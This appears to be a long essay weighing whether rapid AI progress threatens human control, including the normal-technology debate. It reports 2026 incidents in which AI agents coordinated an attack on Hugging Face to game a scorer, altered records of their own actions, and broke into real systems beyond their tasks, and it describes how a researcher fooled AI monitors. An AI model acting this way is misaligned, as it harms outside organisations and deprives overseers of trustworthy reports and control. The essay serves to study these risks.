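Good forecasts can also bring money, and money can buy power. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one company founder says that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Founders have reason to advertise their successes, and among many traders, some will get very lucky. Even if the story is true, gains could not continue at that rate for long, because multiplying the money by the same factor again would mean winning more than $100 billion from other traders.

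### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that in many tests of AI persuasion, people lose little or nothing by being persuaded. In one study, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, though people often give to charity anyway. Results like these are weak evidence that an AI system could talk an engineer into disabling a safety system.

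Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) ran a somewhat harder test in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while a human or an AI model tried to steer them towards right or wrong ones. The human persuaders also earned money for success, but the AI was more persuasive in both directions, and people earned less when it argued for wrong answers. So AI can beat motivated, though not necessarily expert, persuaders even when its advice costs the listener money. The stakes were small, though, and someone unsure of a quiz answer has good reason to listen to advice, so the study doesn't show that an AI could persuade a guard to open a locked door.

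Large-scale persuasion might not need exceptional skill. Suppose a system can talk one person in a thousand into helping it. It will almost certainly fail with any particular official, but if it approaches a million people, it will find about a thousand helpers. Luuk argues that good organisation can reduce this advantage. If launching a weapon requires two particular officers to approve it independently, the same system has about one chance in a million of persuading both. This protection works only for actions that really need separate approvals. For most other purposes, a system with money could pay people to work for it, and they wouldn't have to act against their own interests.

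### Experiments take time

Bostrom's scenario relies on new technology, which usually requires experiments. Luuk argues that intelligence can help a researcher choose better experiments but cannot make those experiments produce results faster. For example, Peter Higgs and others predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists did not detect it until 2012.

Luuk puts this into a simple model. An agent chooses which idea to test next from a pool in which a share r would lead to progress. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, it picks the best idea. Otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a useful idea is therefore

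β + (1 − β)·r

Suppose one idea in 20 is useful. An ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 chooses a useful idea 14.5% of the time, and a superintelligent researcher with β = 0.9 does so 90.5% of the time. If each test takes a week, the ordinary researcher waits about seven weeks on average for a success, and the superintelligent researcher waits a little over a week. Even with perfect judgement, the wait would be one week.

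In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best available idea needed 902 units of time to make every discovery when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were 100 times faster. Luuk also finds that superior intelligence hardly helps when most ideas are good, because anyone can find one. It helps a great deal when most are bad, but each necessary test still takes time, so both cases are a problem for predictions of very fast progress.

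The model's design limits the benefit of intelligence rather severely. Its agents test one idea at a time, and every test takes equally long whoever designs it, but a cleverer researcher might find one experiment that decides among ten ideas, or notice the answer in data someone else has already collected. The maximum gain from intelligence also depends on the numbers Luuk chose. A β of 0.9 can never be more than nine times as good as a β of 0.1, but it could be up to 900 times as good as a β of 0.001. The simulations are therefore better evidence that slow tests limit the pace of progress than that superintelligence would bring only modest gains.

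The development of self-driving cars supports the argument about slow tests. Narayanan and Kapoor compare these cars, which took more than two decades to develop, with AlphaZero, a program that learned games such as chess in hours by playing against itself. Both improved through practice, but a car can hurt people, so developers could expand its practice on real roads only gradually. New drugs and economic policies require experiments on people, which societies limit for good reasons.

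Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. That would shorten the search for a new technology, but someone would still have to build and test it. An explosion in AI research could therefore take months while the physical inventions that followed took years. Luuk accepts that this delay offers much less protection when everything happens inside computers, because a system trying to break into a network can test thousands of ideas quickly.

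### Numbers, speed and access

An AI system might gain power over people without discovering anything, because weapons, power grids, banks and computer networks already exist and give power to whoever controls them. Luuk describes such cases as disasters waiting to happen, in which only a narrow barrier separates an AI system from something already capable of causing a catastrophe.

Large numbers of AI workers could help a system get past such barriers. If AI systems matched expert researchers, OpenAI's chips could support roughly twenty million automated workers, who could look for weaknesses in many organisations at once. If they had laboratories, they could also run experiments in parallel, which would save time when one experiment did not depend on another's result. But numbers do not make up for poor judgement. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question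 below the professionals, far worse than the team of the ten best bots.

Speed helps most when work doesn't have to wait for a person's approval. When Luuk added mandatory approval steps to the simulated digital world, the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The ordinary agent already spent most of its time on bad ideas, so the delays made less difference to it. Waiting for approval greatly slows a system that could otherwise finish its work in seconds. But an approval requirement gives no protection if the system can get around it, and AI agents have already exceeded their permissions in real computer systems.

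People may also remove the barrier themselves. As AI spreads through the economy, companies have a commercial reason to give it access to email, bank accounts and machinery, and to drop approvals that slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem, saying that a person who must approve every action usually either starts approving without checking or loses out to a less careful competitor. They still expect the market to favour control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is Cruise, a self-driving car company that fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo, partly because it lost its licence. But customers and regulators can see a crash. They would get no such warning from an AI system that did its work well while gathering more access, and its good record would be a reason to trust it further.

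## What human control is and why speed is thought to threaten it

People use "control" to mean power over a single AI system, over the development of new ones, or over the direction in which AI takes a whole society. A company that keeps giving a reliable AI system more access may never notice when it can no longer take that access back. Whether it has lost control by then depends on which meaning is used.

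### Systems, development and society

People control a system if they can direct, monitor, correct and stop it. They can have some of these abilities without the others. A bank might be able to switch off its fraud-detection system in a second but not find out why the system froze a customer's account.

Control over development means choosing what the next AI system learns from, which behaviour its training rewards, which tests it has to pass and whether to release it. If AI systems make most of these choices, a company could have little influence over what its next system will do, even if it can switch off every system it owns.

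Control over society's course is people's ability to decide, through governments and other institutions, how they use AI, and to change those decisions later. A company could fully control its systems and their development while everyone outside the company had no say, in which case the term "human control" would be misleading unless we specified which humans had it.

To make these definitions more exact, suppose AI systems run a country's power grid and the operators have a stop button that works every time. The engineers who could run the grid by hand retired ten years ago, so pressing the button would cause a blackout lasting weeks. Nobody dares press it, because the blackout would do more damage than almost any fault in the system. Nobody would dare switch off today's grid either, but few people think it is out of control, because engineers can isolate and repair one part at a time. A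 button that people are afraid to press is therefore most worrying when they have lost every other way of correcting the system.

A supervisor who has to approve 500 changes to a program in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. If the supervisor doesn't understand most of them, signing off means taking the blame for changes without really deciding anything. Patients also agree to operations they don't understand, but they rely on licences, second opinions and records of how earlier patients did. Similarly, the supervisor keeps some control if there is an independent way to find out whether the work was good, early enough to undo it.

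The last case is a market that no one steers, in which hundreds of companies replace staff with perfectly obedient AI systems because their competitors are doing the same. Nobody chose the result. Nobody steers the market for bread either, and it mostly works well, so control over society's course can't require someone to plan every outcome. To have control, people must be able to change the rules when they dislike the outcome, as governments did when they banned leaded petrol. They would lose that ability if those who profited from the new arrangement could block any change to it.

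### Losing control without any sudden event

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy and complain, but also because these institutions need people to function. A government that depends on workers' taxes, and on soldiers who might refuse an order, has a reason to keep both fairly content. If AI systems do the work and the fighting, that reason weakens. Losing influence in one area can also cause people to lose it in another. For example, companies that need few workers could use their wealth to push for laws that make it easier to do without workers.

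Kulveit and colleagues think humans could irreversibly lose their influence even if no AI system disobeys anyone and progress never speeds up. Each step toward that loss may look sensible to the people who take it.

History gives the argument some support. Rulers who live on oil revenue often give their citizens less say, although Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Pensioners are another counterexample, since they do little paid work but have much political influence in many countries. Economic usefulness is one of several sources of influence, and nobody has measured how much influence people would keep without it.

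A sudden loss of control would probably begin with systems that people could not stop or correct, and it might be over in days or months. Better monitoring and more reliable off switches would help against this, but would do almost nothing about a gradual loss, in which every system does what its owner wants.

### The Hugging Face attack

In two sets of incidents in 2026, people briefly lost control of AI systems on a small scale. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of their hacking skills. It meant each agent to work alone, and it had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them attacked Hugging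 Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents obtained private information.

The agents did all this to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they could not complete. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it might help the group. Of the 533 agents active on the message board once the attack had picked up, more than 90% quickly took part.

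They were also surprisingly well organised. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others ran experiments to get results the rest could use, though this was likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, and testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this.

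At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small alterations. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. This is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but altered records also mislead the people who read them.

OpenAI kept some kinds of control. Activity fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended, so they still depended on the company to keep them running. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and they did not examine earlier incidents or check the company's own account.

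### Claude's break-ins

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. The instructions in each test told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access.

| Model | What it did | How it handled signs that its surroundings were real |
|---|---|---|
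| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Investigated, and wrongly concluded that it was using a copy of the whole internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied a real company's user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
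| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic said these incidents were closer to operational failures because the models seemed to think they were attacking a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and gave it clearer signs that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

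Anthropic concluded that the models had two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The internal research model stopped when it recognised its mistake, but in most reruns it continued the attack, so its stopping may have been luck. Anthropic found no attempts to hide anything, no cooperation between models and no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

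A separate incident is harder to blame on the set-up, because Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

### Engineering failures or something worse

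Some security specialists see these incidents mainly as engineering failures. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that the usual principles of computer security still decide the outcome. Anthropic accepts that isolating its tests properly would have prevented its four incidents.

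But isolation is only one layer of protection, and it can fail. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the incidents reflect both poor operational security and alignment problems. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. For agents to do useful work, a company must also eventually connect them to real systems, and the company then depends on the agents' behavior.

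Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, object on more philosophical grounds that the fear of rogue AI contains a contradiction. It imagines a machine with enormous general intelligence that still follows a command so literally that it cannot see when the command has become absurd. They think a truly general intelligence would question the command. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story and cannot notice that it no longer makes sense. They therefore conclude that the incidents show the limits of AI's generality.

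This describes the OpenAI agents rather well. A sensible employee given an impossible task would report that it was impossible, but hundreds of agents attacked another company. The argument fits the Claude incidents less well, because one model stopped when it saw that its surroundings were real and another tried to abort its task. General intelligence doesn't guarantee good judgement in people either, since a fraudster can understand what a job is for and still cheat.

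Even if Archer and Suhendra are right that nothing rebelled, the problem of control remains. A lorry with failed brakes is dangerous without rebelling, and so is a very capable system that cannot tell when to stop. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly rejects the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism but takes seriously the researchers who want a slowdown.

Experts were already divided before these incidents. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in February, some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the consequences could be. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will deploy them. The incidents are evidence about behaviour and deployment, but much weaker evidence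 about whether a future system could keep operating after people decided to shut it down.

None of them required an intelligence explosion either. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would make such problems worse because it would probably speed up the sources of risk more than the things that reduce it, such as safety research, careful discussion inside companies and public understanding. Ord and Chan et al. describe several ways this could lead people to lose control.

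### People leave the research process

People who hand over research to AI systems lose practice at spotting and fixing problems, even if the handover is slow. But a slow handover gives a company time to train staff to oversee the systems. In a fast handover, the systems that staff are learning to supervise may be obsolete by the time the training ends. Chan and colleagues also report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

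The usual reply is that AI can also do safety research. Anthropic's agents far outperformed two human researchers on one safety problem, the supervision of a strong model by a weak one, but results on that problem could be scored. It is much harder to score whether a system would behave well if it thought no one was watching, so automation may speed up research on that question less. If capabilities research became ten times faster and safety research three times faster, safety research would fall behind by seven years' worth of work at the old pace in one year.

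AI systems can also monitor other AI systems, and at the current scale people could hardly do this work without them. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, an automatic scan of about 481 million records picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work. The search found no other cases as severe as the four incidents. An earlier, smaller AI search had missed one of the four because it overlooked a whole set of relevant records.

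A METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitors more directly by spending weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent usually has to write out its reasoning to do difficult work, so METR thinks current models would have great difficulty getting past the monitors.

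This protection depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting what the system is doing, which it did not in the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. That is encouraging, but Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about, which are easier to catch than new ones.

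A safeguard also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month lapse in filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A lapse of that length becomes more dangerous the faster models improve, although speed did not cause this one.

### A flaw passes to the next system

An AI system that helps build its successor can also pass on its faults. It might write training examples that reward the wrong behaviour, or design tests that miss its own weaknesses. This could happen by accident. Ord worries, as do Chan and colleagues, that a misaligned system could also do this on purpose, corrupting every system that comes after it.

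Speed matters because people need time to find the flaw. Suppose that takes six months. If a company builds a new generation every year, people will find the flaw before the next generation inherits it. If the company builds one every month, about six generations will have inherited the flaw by then, and the systems people would ask to help remove it may have it too.

So far, successive models have moved in the other direction. Anthropic recreated parts of the 2026 incidents as tests. In one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has also become less common across Anthropic's released models. Developers can evidently use training to reduce a fault from one generation to the next, at least while people still direct most of the training.

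There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, although it has some evidence that new training exercises reduced it. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how often they would do the same in a real system.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, which limits how much a present-day system could do to its successors. That limit will disappear if the automation of research succeeds. A company could still use an older model that it trusts to check newer ones, but the older model is less able to understand what the newer ones are doing.

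### Larger jumps and fewer warnings

Ord thinks that larger jumps in ability from one model to the next would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. The Hugging Face attack gave society such a chance, because it revealed a serious problem in systems that still depended on their developer's computers. If the next model had been several years more advanced, the first sign of the same problem might have come from agents that could keep themselves running on other computers.

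Careful testing before release could replace some of those warnings, but models are becoming harder to test. METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. The results, along with some information from Anthropic, suggested that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, so as far as METR could tell, it had not missed a sudden jump. METR also saw the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research, which are signs of its limits. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

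Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, which is that they cover only the situations someone has thought to test. Anthropic checked Mythos 5 before release and found no sign of misalignment as serious as the incident later revealed. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company has since added one. The next failure may come from another untested situation, and faster progress would leave less time to discover it in use.

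Warnings also have to lead to a decision. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, so at least one company revises its judgement. Its safety policy also defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, judging by METR's assessment. If experts cannot agree whether a company has met a threshold when progress is twice as fast, they would have even more trouble when it is ten times as fast.

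### A short lead becomes a long one

Faster progress also makes a short lead more valuable. In the extreme case, the leader gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Most people could lose control over society's course even if the leader keeps complete control over its own systems.

Chan and colleagues add that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyber conflict. Rivals who feared this might threaten or attack the state before its lead became too large. If enough governments expected an intelligence explosion, a conflict could start even if the explosion never came.

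One reply is that AI abilities spread quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is small now, but if progress were ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, it would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The spread of AI therefore protects people best when progress is slow, and it also gives dangerous abilities to more people.

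Another reply is that some abilities help defenders more than attackers, so developing those abilities first would make everyone safer. This might be true of finding and fixing software flaws, if defenders get access first and install the fixes promptly. Nobody can predict whether an intelligence explosion would produce these abilities before the more dangerous ones.

### Checks on human power

A government or company with very capable, obedient AI could also escape the control of other people. Courts, parliaments, competitors and the press limit one another's power. Chan and colleagues argue that these limits hold only while no one can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". For example, they write, someone with secret access to an advanced system could use it to design a separate appeal to each important decision-maker.

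Speed makes this worse because most checks are slow. A court may need a year to hear a case, and a newspaper may need months to investigate. A group that could plan and carry out years of work in a few weeks might finish before anyone had the evidence to object. Outsiders may not know which AI models the group has. For example, one of the four models in Anthropic's break-ins was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5.

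Chan and colleagues suggest giving judges, legislators and citizens capable AI too, so that they can examine what a powerful organisation is doing. This could work well where the problem is too much material to read. It would help less if the organisation kept the important information secret, or used a much better system than anyone else had.

Independent review is the most developed check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents inside the companies. Review can also expose weak arguments. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in February that automated research posed a very low risk, but it would probably have disagreed based on the company's evidence alone.

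These reviewers cannot enter a company without its consent. Anthropic was able to redact METR's assessment of the company's research speed, and OpenAI had a similar right over the Hugging Face investigation. Both companies allowed unusually deep access but could refuse it next time. A company that had just gained a long lead would have more to hide from its competitors and less need for their goodwill.

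## Whether fast technological change is ordinary

A long lead gives a company power over outsiders only if it can use better AI to change the world before they respond. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could do this quickly, because earlier technologies took decades to change how people live and work. Their normal technology thesis is the most developed version of a common reply to fears about an intelligence explosion, that fast technological change is ordinary and societies have coped with it before.

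### Three meanings of "ordinary"

People who call AI ordinary may mean that its effects will be gradual, that it is similar in kind to earlier technologies, or that familiar tools such as safety rules, courts and insurance will be enough to manage it. One of these can be true without the others. Fossil fuels warmed the planet gradually, but familiar tools have not stopped the warming. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly and were unlike earlier weapons, yet governments partly controlled them with familiar tools such as treaties and inspections.

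*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly treat "gradual" as meaning "continuous with the past", and then treat that as meaning "normal". A transformation could take decades and still be unlike any before it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI systems gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do.

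Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say they never used "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They count electricity and the internet as normal, and write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made the contrast with superintelligence clear. They argue that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. This clarifies the term, but they still have to show that the usual treatment would work for AI.

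"Gradual" is also ambiguous, because continuous change can still be fast. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of imminent superintelligence, accepts that progress will be continuous. The group compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but which you wouldn't want to ski down. Human control depends on how much changes in the time people need to respond.

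### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into stages. A contributor to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with an example from law. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and the tool's spread through law firms is diffusion. Diffusion has two parts, since people can start using a tool long before their organisations change to make the most of it. The examples below come from slides Narayanan prepared for the World Bank.

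| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation, or building products | An AI code editor | Making a capable model reliable, and learning what organisations never wrote down |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
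| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and social norms |

A breakthrough at the first stage has little effect until people finish the slower work of the later stages. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that their argument holds even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast.

They expect the longest delays where mistakes could do serious harm. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to check, as hospitals found with a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds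 of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that doctors had spotted the problem.

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This change required new buildings, management methods and training.

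Part of this delay was physical, because factory buildings last for decades and owners had good reason not to tear down sound ones. A company whose staff work on computers can reorganise them without constructing a new building. Electrification is therefore a better guide to how AI will spread through hospitals and factories than to how it will spread through software companies, where AI research happens.

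### What the authors changed in 2026

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were giving more weight to how far AI might advance. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on such research and its performance on tasks that are easy to check. But they still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects.

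Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who want technology to fit existing institutions. In medicine, for example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They want to know whether computer simulations and different rules could shorten the trials.

This suggests that slow diffusion is not inevitable. If reformers removed the obstacles, patients would benefit sooner, and AI would also change society faster than the original thesis predicted. In 2025, the authors argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. They now say that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change", which will be hard for institutions that change slowly. The two statements are compatible, since control and adaptation are different tasks, but the second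 is much less reassuring.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi defend a different kind of continuity in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They class language models with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as social technologies, which they define as systematic ways of reorganising relationships among people. A language model connects its users with the people who wrote the text it learned from, although the users seem to be dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi think it is a mistake to see such models as developing into self-motivated agents.

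In their view, the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution and has been far messier than anyone could have foreseen. They are right that people already live among large systems that nobody fully understands or directs. But the Industrial Revolution is an odd source of comfort, because it brought child labour, crowded slums and political upheaval, and people who lived through its first decades could not know that their great-grandchildren would be rich.

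Their point about agents is harder to reconcile with the events of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the underlying model is a social technology, as a library is, we still need to know what the agents built on it will do unsupervised, because unlike a library, they can break into other systems.

### An explosion inside a company

Scott Alexander and the other members of the AI Futures Project think that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users of AI, and that the most aggressive users will set the pace. In their scenario, three groups matter most: AI companies, governments and the military. An AI company has expert staff, little regulation of its internal work and strong reasons to use its newest model immediately. The original normal technology essay explicitly excludes military AI, so it does not cover the third group.

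Anthropic's own figures support this objection. Claude took over about a quarter of the company's research and development work within five months. This was a reorganisation of work, the part of diffusion that took factories decades. Anthropic's code-review bottleneck showed that AI companies still face organisational obstacles, but these seem to last months.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, and an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. It may need real-world data, for instance, or the results of slow experiments.

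Their standard example is the slow development of self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay is due to how much data current systems need, and future systems may need less. This is a good answer about learning, but it is weaker on how long it takes to show that a car is safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles. Even a car that learned to drive in an afternoon would have to cover a very long distance before anyone could show from its record that it killed fewer people than human drivers do.

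AI companies can skip that kind of proof when they use a model internally. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, but the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any product existed. Either a test counts as deployment, in which case deployment can begin as soon as a model works, without waiting for the slow stages, or development can be dangerous too. In both cases, slow diffusion protects the economy from sudden change much better than it protects outsiders from an accident inside an AI company.

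Governments might also remove obstacles on purpose. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* recounts that in *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones where some of the usual barriers don't apply. The scenario is fictional, but governments have often suspended ordinary rules when they feared losing a war.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), written jointly by members of both camps, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology before that point, and that the world would not be normal if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this to happen, because they think building strong AGI would require a long period of feedback from the real world. Both camps consider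 rapid, secret improvement of AI dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

Both sides also expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. The 3-SAT method, whose core an Anthropic model found unaided, appeared less than a year after that forecast. If that counts as science, even the side known for expecting fast progress was too cautious. The method has not transformed the economy, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but their expectation of a long wait for strong AGI now looks less secure.

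### Harm without wide adoption

Slow diffusion limits harm only when the harm requires many users. A single group with a capable model could attack a hospital's computers before most hospitals had adopted AI software. The journalist Derek Thompson rejects the normal technology thesis on safety for this kind of reason, though he accepts it on jobs, where growth and unemployment have looked unremarkable.

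Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker does not need to go through slow organisational adoption. Their argument that misuse can be managed therefore rests on resilience and on whether a new ability helps defenders more than attackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan use software security as their example. For years, programmers have had free tools that find flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. These tools search on a scale no person could match, and attackers can download them as easily as defenders can. Defenders still benefited more, because they could examine their own systems more closely and fix the flaws they found. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was not smooth. When viruses and worms first spread across the internet, fifteen-year-olds could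 bring down major websites.

That history shows that defenders can recover from a bad start. It is less useful for judging a very fast change, because defenders had years to improve after their early failures, and downed websites could be restored. A society could not learn from a first engineered pandemic without suffering much worse harm, and developers might not get a second chance to control a misaligned AI system that had already copied itself to outside computers.

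### How fast AI has spread

AI has spread unusually fast, measured by the number of people who have used it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, nearly 53% of people had taken up generative AI within three years of its public launch, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people took up AI faster than most technologies in history, and that newer technologies generally spread faster than older ones.

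Americans adopted generative AI quickly but used it for a small share of their work. In an August 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults used it, compared with 20% who used personal computers three years after those reached the mass market. But workers used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and the economists who ran the survey estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. This implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, even if people used AI for a fifth of all working hours, total productivity would rise by only about 5%.

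Reorganising work could raise the 25% itself, much as separate motors made factories more productive. A lawyer can use AI to draft the same letters a little faster, but a firm could gain far more by redesigning its service so that one lawyer supervises the work of fifty AI agents. The widely quoted adoption figures count both lawyers as users.

Surveys of AI use in particular professions give very different results depending on the question. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI jumped from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Much of the other use was for routine tasks such as transcribing notes.

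They also separate deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. This is their most striking statistic, but it became weaker evidence of slow diffusion when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose a reasoning model automatically. Use rose dramatically because the company had changed a default, even though users hadn't changed their habits.

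Narayanan and Kapoor have a persuasive explanation of why AI adoption feels faster than it is. In the 1990s, high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet before they relied on it. Now everyone has access to AI immediately and has to keep deciding whether to use it for each new purpose, and they mostly decide not to. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the personal computer is the wrong comparison and that social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off in years, are closer. That would considerably shorten the expected delay before AI is widely adopted, though not to the months of an intelligence explosion.

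### Steady growth since 1870, and the longer record

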